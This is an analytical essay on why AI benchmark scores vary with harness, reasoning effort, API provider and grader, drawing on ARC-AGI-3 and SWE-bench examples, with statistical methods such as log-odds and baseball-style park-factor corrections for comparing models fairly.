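# Comparing AI models tested under different harnesses, prompts and compute budgets

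## What goes into an AI capability score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage of those tasks that an AI model gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers, customers and governments use them to rank models. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it needs a harness to work through a task with many steps. The harness, often called a "scaffold", is software that supplies the prompt and tools, manages the model's memory and determines when the model stops. The model and harness together make up a system, and the score measures how well that system performs, not the model alone.

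OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the ARC Prize foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize designed the standard harness to carry forward only the notes a model writes down. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Testing cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the Provider Adapter.

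The 99.9% figure comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. News outlets then reported it alongside 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been tested in the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces this mismatch in harnesses and admits that the outlet's launch coverage had repeated it.

### One task, from prompt to grade

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report and the project's code from before a human fixed the bug, and has to write a patch (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

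The run begins with a prompt template, the fixed wording into which the harness inserts each task. Epoch AI, a research organisation, documents its template in *SWE-bench Verified*. The template contains the bug report, the available tools and the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the model may read and write on the task. It also tells the model not to change the project's tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function, update the tests to match, and then fail because the grader runs the original tests.

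The model writes its reply one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. Sampling temperature controls how often it departs from the likeliest token; at zero it should always take the likeliest. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which governs how much they think before they act. Its influence can depend heavily on the harness, as ARC Prize's runs of Astra show:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
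| --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% score came from a "max" run and the 99.9% score from a "high" run, so the two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness. When effort is equal, the gap between harnesses is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". Oddly, in the standard column, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

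The harness also determines which tools the model can use. Epoch AI's usual harness is a plain loop in which the model takes one action, sees the output and gets a reminder of its remaining budget. The model can run shell commands and has two tools for editing files. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave models only a terminal when it ran SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with only a terminal and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. OpenAI had reported 57.7%, so using the same named harness closed a little over half of the gap and left three points.

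A conversation can become too long for a model to read at once. Context handling is the harness's policy for what to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness held back GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding its private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized earlier messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's later runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

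Every run also needs a stopping rule. Epoch AI allows two million tokens of new reading and writing, plus twenty million tokens of re-read history, and a model that exceeds either limit must submit whatever it has. Epoch AI reports that models almost never get that far unless they are stuck in a loop. CAIS also sets a time limit of 100 minutes per task, which, unlike a token limit, penalises models whose servers are slow. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Brand and Denain note that some harnesses write several candidate patches and pick one to submit, which raises both the score and the cost.

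The last component is the grader. On SWE-bench Verified, it applies the model's patch and runs the tests that the bug had broken, along with tests that worked before and should still work. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark on the basis of a higher estimate, published in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark.

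Tests can also be too lenient. The evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review patches that had passed, and found that many would not be merged (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). If the grader is a language model, scores also depend on which model is used. When Snorkel AI (2026) replaced a single judge with a panel of two on its own coding benchmark, scores fell by around 4% on average.

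### Epoch AI's survey of the choices

Epoch AI's newsletter has examined how much each link in this chain can move a score. Its running example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions that needs hardly any harness. Even so, four widely used software packages for running the test have four different prompt templates, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. It could not distinguish these differences from chance, and repeated runs of one setup varied about as much.

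When a task involves tools, the harness can make a large difference to the score. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the harness the most influential part of the benchmark setup.

For open models, which many companies host on their own servers, Epoch AI found the API provider (the company whose servers answer the evaluator's requests) to be at least as troublesome. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the extremes from Epoch AI's chart for one model, GLM-4.6: around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Little of that spread reflects what the model knows. Some providers rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit, and others returned empty or truncated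 answers. One ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so all three levels performed alike. Epoch AI also counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers, which it does not normally do in its published scores, so a careful evaluator would probably see a narrower spread.

Access restrictions can also complicate the scoring of closed models. Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for sensitive subjects, and according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, flagged prompts were either refused or answered by a weaker model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports two scores for the successor model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The score is 85.0% if tasks completed with a substitute model's help count as successes and 79.0% if they count as failures.

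### Why the settings end up unequal

Much of the inequality comes from how laboratories announce models. A company runs its own new model with its newest harness and highest effort setting, then fills the other columns of the table with numbers from rivals' announcements and public leaderboards. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined four launch tables from a single week and found the same blocks of figures repeated from one to the next. Where companies had not copied figures, their numbers could differ widely. On AutomationBench, Anthropic's table listed 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta's listed 50.3% and 46.7%. Both tables have Opus 5 ahead, but a reader who took one model's score from each could make Opus 5's score look more than two and a half times as high as Sol's, or Sol's about 1.7 times as high as Opus 5's.

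Leaderboards that accept submissions mix different kinds of systems by design. The main SWE-bench board accepts everything from a simple loop to systems that make several attempts and review them. Its organisers keep a separate board, on which every model runs in the same minimal harness, to rank models rather than systems. Harnesses also change over time. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, scores rose significantly, but it re-ran only the key models.

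*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit of published papers, puts the cost of running agent benchmarks at thousands of dollars per model, so full reruns of every rival model are rare. To save money, Epoch AI averaged four runs per provider in its GPQA Diamond comparison, where 8 to 32 are customary. Models also use different interfaces, and testing them all through the same one can favor some over others. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the industry's common format.

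Readers often cannot find out what differed. The same audit found papers that named a sampling method but left out the token cap, and others that did not make clear whether a score came from a single attempt or the best of a thousand. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless evaluators disclose the harness.

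### Confounds, sampling error and log-odds

A confound is a difference in test conditions that could produce a score gap otherwise credited to the models. In the mismatched ARC-AGI-3 comparison, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 7.8%, a gap of 92.1 points. With both models in the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which reduces the gap to 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points, about two fifths of the advertised lead, came from the change of setup.

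That lead was large enough to survive the correction, but many are not. Zhang and colleagues cite a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard on which six leading models, all in one standard harness, score between 41.0% and 45.9%. The top one, Claude Opus 4.5, scores 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. If the sixth-placed model gained as much from a change of harness, it would outscore the other five in the standard harness. Whether it would is uncertain, because *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found in controlled comparisons that rankings from different harnesses agree much more closely on some benchmarks than on others.

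Sampling error is the part of a score that comes from chance: which tasks happened to be in the test, and how the model's random draws fell on the day. Its usual measure is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed score and the one an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A score of 60% on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or about 5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, here from 50% to 70%. For the gap between two such scores from separate sets of tasks, the standard error is larger, about 7 points. (When both models take the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task, which usually narrows the error.)

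The formula gives a standard error of 3 points for one run on Epoch AI's 198 questions, so a range of 74% to 80% across several settings could be noise. Prompts may still affect GPQA Diamond scores, but a true effect of two or three points would be very hard to detect in a test of that size. Small agent tests are even noisier. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks, and 13 of the same 15 on an identical rerun at temperature zero. Only 22.8% of the evaluation software packages surveyed in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) can report uncertainty.

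Halving sampling error takes four times as many tasks, and no amount of extra data removes a confound. For example, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, averaged over sixteen runs. Another sixteen runs would not have closed the gap. Epoch AI attributes it to different evaluation settings but cannot say which ones, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and the temperature.

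Percentage points are an awkward unit for correcting a confound, because a harness that adds 10 points to a model at 50% cannot add 10 points to a model at 95%. Log-odds avoid this problem, since adding to them or subtracting from them never pushes a score above 100% or below zero. A score's log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, so 50% becomes ln(50/50) = 0 and 60% becomes ln(60/40) = 0.41. Suppose a harness adds 0.41 to every model's log-odds, which multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by 1.5. A model at 50% rises to 60%, one at 90% to about 93%, and one at 5% to about 7%.

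The scale does not guarantee that a harness adds the same amount for every model, so this remains an assumption. The scale also fails at the extremes, where a perfect score, for example, has no failures to divide by. It doesn't suit every benchmark either. ARC-AGI-3 scores compare a model's number of actions with a human baseline, so they are not simple counts of successes and failures.

### Why sport is a useful source of method

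Sports analysts have worked on this problem for decades, because they rank competitors who never met under equal conditions. Some baseball parks yield more home runs than others, so analysts adjust a hitter's record for the park. A racing driver's results depend partly on the car, so analysts separate the driver's contribution from the car's by comparing teammates and following drivers who change teams. When rain shortens a one-day cricket match, officials use a formula to revise the second team's target based on the overs and wickets it has left. These methods have been used publicly for a long time, and their failures are well known.

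AI evaluators can run the same model in two harnesses on the same tasks in the same week, as long as its developer keeps it available and someone pays for the tokens. This gives them an advantage over people who compare baseball players across eras, who can't test a hitter from the 1920s in a modern ballpark.

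## What a comparison is meant to show

Whether a baseball analyst should correct a hitter's record for the ballpark depends on what the analyst wants to measure. The correction makes sense for judging how good the hitter is, but not for counting how many runs he produced for his team last season, because the team did play half its games in that park.

Before AI evaluators correct a score, they have to choose the target of comparison, which is the quantity they want to estimate. Statisticians call this the estimand. The choice determines whether a difference in test conditions is a confound or part of what they want to measure. When OpenAI and ARC Prize argued in 2026 about how to test models on ARC-AGI-3, they disagreed about the target and hardly disputed each other's numbers.

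### Four possible targets

Let S(m, h) stand for the score that model m would average in harness h if an evaluator could rerun the same tasks without limit. Here h covers everything around the model, including the prompt, tools, effort setting and token budget. Most comparisons aim at one of four quantities:

- The model averaged over a range of harnesses: A(m) = Σ w(h) × S(m, h), where the weights w(h) add up to 1 and set how much each harness counts.
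- The model under one common harness: C(m) = S(m, h₀), where h₀ is the same for every model.
- The best performance anyone can elicit: B(m) = max S(m, h), the highest score in any harness that the rules allow.
- The system as deployed, at its cost: the pair S(m, hₘ) and K(m, hₘ), where hₘ is the harness that the maker supplies with model m and K is the average cost of a task.

An average over harnesses is useful to a company that hasn't yet written the software it will use the model in. The result depends on the choice of harnesses and their weights, so an evaluator has to publish both. Testing the models in one common harness, h₀, takes much less compute, but it only shows which model does better in h₀, and the order may differ in other harnesses.

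A model's best performance is harder to measure. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do, and nobody can try every combination. The best score an evaluator finds may therefore be well below the true maximum. Chance tends to inflate that score, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If two equally good setups each vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 points, taking the higher of their two scores overstates performance by 5.6 points on average.

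When deployed systems have tied scores, cost can decide the comparison. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra on the company's index, a composite of many benchmarks, at about 15% of the cost per task. A customer who cares about both score and cost can easily choose Sol. When one system is better but also more expensive, the customer has to decide how much an extra point is worth before ranking them.

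The same difference between two test runs can matter in different ways:

| Difference | Average over harnesses | One common harness | Best elicited | As deployed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the harness handles memory | Averages out | Confound | Part of the answer | Part of the answer |
| Reasoning effort | Averages out | Confound | Part of the answer | Part of the answer |
| Time spent tuning the harness | Confound | Confound | Confound | Part of the answer |
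| Set of tasks | Confound | Confound | Confound | Confound |

The effects of memory and effort average out only if every model runs under the same range of settings. Tuning time is the least obvious row. Suppose engineers spend three months on the harness for one model and an afternoon on the harness for another. Customers benefit from the three months of work, so it belongs in a comparison of deployed systems. In a comparison of the best each model can do, the less-tuned model's score falls further below its maximum than the other's, so the gap between the two scores partly reflects how the engineers spent their time.

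### The official harness and OpenAI's two settings

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the model a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to sixteen colours and accepts a few simple actions, such as a key press or a click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the model has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. Under the scoring rule in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level is a human baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, squared. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10/20)² = 25%. Later levels carry more weight, and ARC Prize cuts off a model that uses more than five times the human median number of actions.

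Because the score squares a model's efficiency, it magnifies any effect the harness has on that efficiency. On a level that the model finishes regardless of the harness, halving the number of actions quadruples the score, up to a cap slightly above the human baseline.

Each turn in ARC Prize's official harness begins with the current grid. The model thinks privately, then writes a reply that ends in an action. The harness carries out the action and keeps the reply but discards the private thinking, so the model loses anything it worked out but didn't write in the reply. The prompt includes the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so the model can leave notes for itself.

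The 175,000-character limit on the history is also tight. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 grids. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a level that takes around fifty actions, so a model could lose the start of a level from its history before reaching the end. Software that supplies a prompt and prunes the history is a harness by the usual definition, though ARC Prize described this arrangement as testing without one.

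OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier private reasoning still in the conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex keep it there. Both products also condense conversations that get too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. These two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% in July 2026. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

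With its reasoning retained, Sol spent less time thinking before each move, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It also followed more coherent strategies. In one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol finished all six. The overall result overstates the gain in efficiency because of the squared scoring. If Sol had finished the same levels both times, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency would have nearly tripled its score. OpenAI reports one score for the two settings together, so how much each contributed to the gain is unknown.

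Five days before OpenAI published this result, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had taken the official record with 30.2%, against Sol's 7.8%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger reasoning. The lead is sound as a comparison of the models under a common harness, but the scores don't establish that explanation, because OpenAI's experiment suggests that part of Sol's deficit came from lost memory.

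The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol was tested with OpenAI's settings and Opus 5 with the official harness, but the more serious problem is that they played different games. Sol's score comes from the 25 public games, while official scores, including Opus 5's, come from 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to developers' servers during testing.

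Because the task sets differ, 38.3% against 30.2% isn't a valid comparison for any of the four targets. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. At the same ratio, its 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private games, well behind Opus 5. But one model's ratio is a weak basis for a conversion, and ARC Prize has been inconsistent about which set is harder. In its April 2026 paper, ARC Prize described the public games as materially easier. In the testing policy it had in force in November, it described them as harder and said it expected higher scores on the semi-private games.

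### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

By the time ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had added the Provider Adapter, which has the same two settings. The table shows what the change of harness did to Astra's score and costs on the semi-private games, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Points gained with the Provider Adapter | Cost in the Standard harness | Cost in the Provider Adapter |
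| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra's headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different harnesses and different effort levels. If the comparison is meant to show how the harness affects Astra's score, the difference in effort is a confound, and the right scores to compare are those at maximum effort, 62.7% and 98.6%. The headline scores are the right ones for comparing the best result Astra reached in each harness, since effort can then vary.

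The choice between 98.6% and 99.9% hardly matters here, because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, and Astra's Provider Adapter scores vary by about a point without rising steadily with effort.

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, which strengthens the case for it. At "max", the 55 games cost about $475 each in the Standard harness and $315 each in the Provider Adapter. (ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.) When Astra solved a game at the same effort level in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

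The bottom row is puzzling because the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 61.5 points even with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting switches off private reasoning, there is almost no reasoning to retain, so most of the gain must come from compaction or some other part of the Provider Adapter. OpenAI put retained reasoning first in its account of Sol, but the handling of old messages may matter just as much for Astra.

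### The leading models in November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about a week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports Standard scores for both, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Adding the Provider Adapter scores gives a different winner depending on the target:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
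| Standard harness | 70.3% | 81.2% | 49.8% |
| Provider Adapter | 100% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| Equal-weight average | 85% | 89% | 74% |

Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't name the harness. The score is almost certainly from the Provider Adapter harness, since the same column has Provider Adapter scores for the other two models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% instead of 81.2% for Fable 5.2 in the Standard harness, which doesn't change the order of the models.

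Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points if the comparison is meant to show performance in one common, plain harness. If it is meant to show performance in the better of these two harnesses, Astra leads by a little over 2 points, which is close to the variation in the earlier Astra's single runs. Fable 5.2 also leads on the average of the two, unless the Standard harness gets less than about 17% of the weight. But two harnesses are a small sample of the software people use, so the average is weak evidence about models in general.

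Ranking the three as deployed would require their costs and evidence that the Provider Adapter resembles the products customers buy. The adapter uses the makers' memory features, but a coding product like Codex also has tools that ARC Prize doesn't turn on.

### A plain harness or the maker's own

ARC Prize's main argument for a plain harness is that a benchmark of general intelligence shouldn't reward human ingenuity in preparing for it. To show how far preparation can go, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A subtler harness might contain hints about how such games tend to work. In both cases, the harness's builders have done some of the thinking the test is supposed to measure.

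*ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and ARC Prize then tested them on the full public set. One harness, from Duke, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because TR87 isn't one of the three games the researchers worked from. It shows that the benefit is erratic but can extend to at least one new game.

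ARC Prize has two further reasons for testing this way. Human testers start with no tools and no briefing, so a plain interface keeps the comparison with people fair. ARC Prize also expects developers to build a harness technique into their models if it is general enough, as OpenAI did when it built step-by-step reasoning, originally a prompting technique, into o1. The improvement would then show up in a plain test without any change to the harness.

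Another argument for the plain harness is that it still separates the three leading models. Their November scores span 31 points with the plain harness but less than 3 with the Provider Adapter.

The plain harness does not affect every model equally. Scores are lower than with the Provider Adapter by 16.5 points for Fable 5.2, almost 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and almost 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. Some of that may come from how each company trains its models to remember things. There was also a dispute over whether the July tests had even nominally equal conditions. According to The Decoder, the main disagreement was whether ARC Prize had accessed Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, the difference in interfaces confounded the official gap between Sol and Opus 5, even for someone who wanted a common harness.

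OpenAI argues that evaluators should test models with the settings its products use. The best reason for this is that hardly anyone uses Sol in a way that wipes its reasoning after every move, so a score of 7.8% describes a system with almost no users. Retained reasoning and compaction are ordinary features of ChatGPT and Codex, and contain no hints about puzzle games. OpenAI adds that it had been misled before by a low public score, which turned out to come from a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

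Relevance to customers is a better reason to report the score than to rank models by it. When each maker chooses the settings, a ranking reflects the engineering around the models as well as the models. Outsiders can't inspect all of that engineering, because the reasoning that the Provider Adapter carries forward is hidden even from ARC Prize. A maker also has an incentive to keep looking for settings that raise its own model's score and to stop early on a rival's. OpenAI recommended that anyone comparing models use OpenAI's settings, but that doesn't settle what the equivalent settings would be for Anthropic's or Google's models.

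François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, replied with a rule for which settings are acceptable. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use. OpenAI's two settings were legitimate by that rule. Chollet admitted that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered it acceptable as long as the settings and cost are clearly reported.

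This is a sensible rule for keeping answers out of the harness. It doesn't make the comparison equal, because a reader who knows that two models had different settings still doesn't know how they would have compared under the same ones. The rule also depends on a developer's intentions, which are hard to check. For example, a company could tune a general memory feature by trial and error on the public games, then release it to all its customers.

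ARC Prize and OpenAI ultimately disagree about note-taking. A model in the Standard harness has to recognise what it will need later and write it down. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to do this, so it treats the skill as part of what the test measures. OpenAI considers the requirement a handicap that its products don't impose. More data won't resolve the disagreement, because ARC Prize can take Astra's 36-point gap at maximum effort as evidence of poor note-taking, while OpenAI can take it as evidence of a poor test. I think OpenAI has the better case for anyone choosing a product, though ARC Prize has the better case for its own, narrower question.

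### Safety testing and publishing both scores

People who want to misuse a model won't restrict themselves to a plain harness or the maker's settings. An evaluator testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, for example, should look for the best performance anyone could elicit, because a low score from a poor harness would be falsely reassuring.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how large the error can be. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. Sol scored 95.4% with Schema. On the same public games it had scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, so even its maker's settings produced less than half the score it reached with Schema. Opus 5's official score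 of 30.16% also seems to understate what it can do, since Strands Agents reports 99.95% for it in the company's open-source harness.

Letting a model write and run programs may change what the games test, but a safety evaluator need not object, since attackers can run programs too. However, any model connected to the replay harness would score 100% on the public games, so the best possible score is meaningless unless the rules exclude harnesses that contain the answers. For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent rule might exclude harnesses in which a human expert has already done the hard part.

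A model's best score across several harnesses is also a poor basis for ranking it against other models. Zeng and colleagues first ran Sol at its "xhigh" effort setting, then reran any game that scored below 80 at "max" and kept the higher score. This probably inflates the result slightly, because some of the second runs will have been lucky. A safety evaluator can accept this, since overestimating a dangerous ability by a few points usually does less harm than missing it. In a ranking, a few points could reverse the order, and so could an extra week of work on one model's harness.

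Since the Astra tests, ARC Prize has planned to label and report Standard and Provider Adapter results separately. This lets researchers compare models in a plain harness, while customers can see results from a setup closer to the product. Reporting both also shows the gap between them, such as the 30 points GPT-6.2 Astra loses when it has to rely on its own notes, which readers couldn't learn from the 100% score alone.

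Running everything twice is expensive. At list prices, Astra's twelve runs on the semi-private games cost about $358,500. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but the cheapest of the twelve cost more than $17,000. An organisation that could not afford this would have to test fewer models or fewer effort levels.

Two scores are also useful only if each stays labelled with its harness. The November copy of ARC Prize's *Results* has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, with 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6. The first score comes from the Provider Adapter and the other two from the official harness, but the column doesn't show this.

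## Correcting for a harness that helps every model equally

Published scores for different models often come from two different harnesses. The best remedy is to rerun the models under one harness. When that is too expensive, an evaluator can estimate what a model tested under one harness would have scored under the other. The estimate is simplest if switching harnesses helps every model by the same amount. Baseball analysts have long made the same assumption about how ballparks affect players' statistics.

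### Baseball's park factor

Coors Field, home of the Colorado Rockies, is a mile above sea level, and the ball carries further in the thin air. High scores there could also come from strong Rockies hitters or weak Rockies pitchers, so analysts compare the team's home games with its own away games and count the runs of both sides:

park factor = (runs per game at home) / (runs per game away)

Major League Baseball's glossary entry *Ballpark Factor* uses the Colorado Rockies' 2018 season as an example. The Rockies and their opponents scored 849 runs in 81 games at Coors Field and 676 runs in 82 away games. Dividing the home rate of 10.48 runs per game by the away rate of 8.24 gives a park factor of 1.271.

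Dividing a Rockies hitter's whole record by 1.271 would overcorrect, because he plays only half his games at Coors Field. FanGraphs' *Park factors 5 year regressed* adjusts the factor in three steps. It first compares the park with the whole league, including the park itself, which lowers 1.271 to 1.249 in a league of fifteen teams. It then halves the excess over 1, which gives 1.124. Finally, it applies shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward the average, more strongly when there is less data. It keeps 60% of the remaining excess if the factor is based on one season and 90% if it is based on four or more, so the final factor is 1.075 or 1.112. Dividing by 1.112 turns 100 runs for a Rockies hitter into about 90. The article acknowledges that the percentages seem arbitrary.

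Analysts use several seasons of data because a single season is so noisy. Osborne and Levine (2025), in *Personnel-adjustment for home run park effects in Major League Baseball*, cite Arizona's Chase Field, whose home-run factor rose from 48 in 2002 to 116 in 2003, on a scale where 100 means equal rates at home and away. Part-season figures are even noisier. ESPN's *MLB Park Factors* (2026) listed Pittsburgh's PNC Park at 1.233 on 24 May, almost level with Coors Field at 1.232.

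Averaging over years also has a drawback, because parks change. FanGraphs restarts its average after a major renovation. Baseball Prospectus' *An updated system of park factors and volatility* recommends using a single season, because cameras now measure the speed and angle of every hit. In its tests, a home-run factor from the current season had an average error of 0.094, compared with 0.110 for one from the previous three seasons.

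A single factor is also accurate only if every hitter gains in the same proportion, and some don't. Juan Pierre, who rarely hit the ball deep, spent three seasons at Coors Field and then put up almost identical numbers in Florida, according to Baseball Prospectus' *Manufactured runs a walk in the park*. A park correction would have lowered his Coors Field numbers even though the park hadn't helped him. The article still favours the correction for measuring how much he helped his team win, because a run was worth less at Coors Field whoever scored it. In 2020, Dodger Stadium had a run factor of 104.6 for right-handed batters and 94.7 for left-handed ones, so a combined factor close to 100 would have been wrong for both.

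The factor therefore depends partly on who bats in a park. Osborne and Levine point out that left-handers account for 42% of plate appearances across the league but 51% in Cleveland.

### Anchor models

Evaluators can estimate the difference between two harnesses by running one model, called an anchor model, on the same tasks in both. Educational testers use the same design when they give two exams to one group of people, which Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests* calls common-person equating.

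Suppose three anchors produce these made-up scores:

| Anchor | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 52% | 12 | 0.486 |
| B | 55% | 66% | 11 | 0.463 |
| C | 70% | 79% | 9 | 0.478 |

Anchor A's log-odds rise from ln(40/60) = −0.405 in harness 1 to ln(52/48) = 0.080 in harness 2, a gain of 0.486 when calculated from the unrounded values. The average gain over the three anchors is 0.475.

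A new model, D, was tested only in harness 2, where it scored 85%. Its log-odds there are ln(85/15) = 1.735. Subtracting 0.475 leaves 1.26. Converting that back to a percentage with 1/(1 + e^−1.26) gives an estimated score of about 78% for D in harness 1.

Subtracting the average gain in points, 10.7, would have given 74%. Dividing by the average ratio of the scores, 1.21, which is closer to baseball's method, would have given 70%. The three answers span 8 points, even though they use the same anchors and the same 85% and differ only in the scale.

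The estimate also inherits the anchors' sampling error. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, each anchor's gain has a standard error of about 0.3 in log-odds, and the average of the three has one of about 0.17. A 95% interval for the harness effect then runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.82, which puts D anywhere from 71% to 83% before allowing for any luck in D's own run. With 500 tasks the range narrows to 75% to 80%. (These figures leave out the precision to be gained by comparing the runs task by task.)

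Model D is also stronger than any of the anchors, so its conversion is an extrapolation. Adding an anchor that scores about 90% in harness 2 would be safer. Old anchor runs are useful only if the harness version hasn't changed, because an update can change how much the harness helps.

### Why the scale matters

Baseball can use ratios because runs have no upper limit. Benchmark scores stop at 100%, but multiplying by the average ratio would convert a score of 85% in harness 1 to 103% in harness 2. Adjusting by a fixed number of percentage points fails for low scores, since it would convert 8% in harness 2 to −3% in harness 1. Adjusting the log-odds converts that 8% to 5%.

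There is a better reason for log-odds than staying within bounds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steep the curve is, so the log-odds of the score equal α(C − D). If a better harness lowers the difficulty by d, every model's log-odds rise by αd. The gain in percentage points is largest for models scoring near 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%, as in the anchors' gains of 12, 11 and 9.

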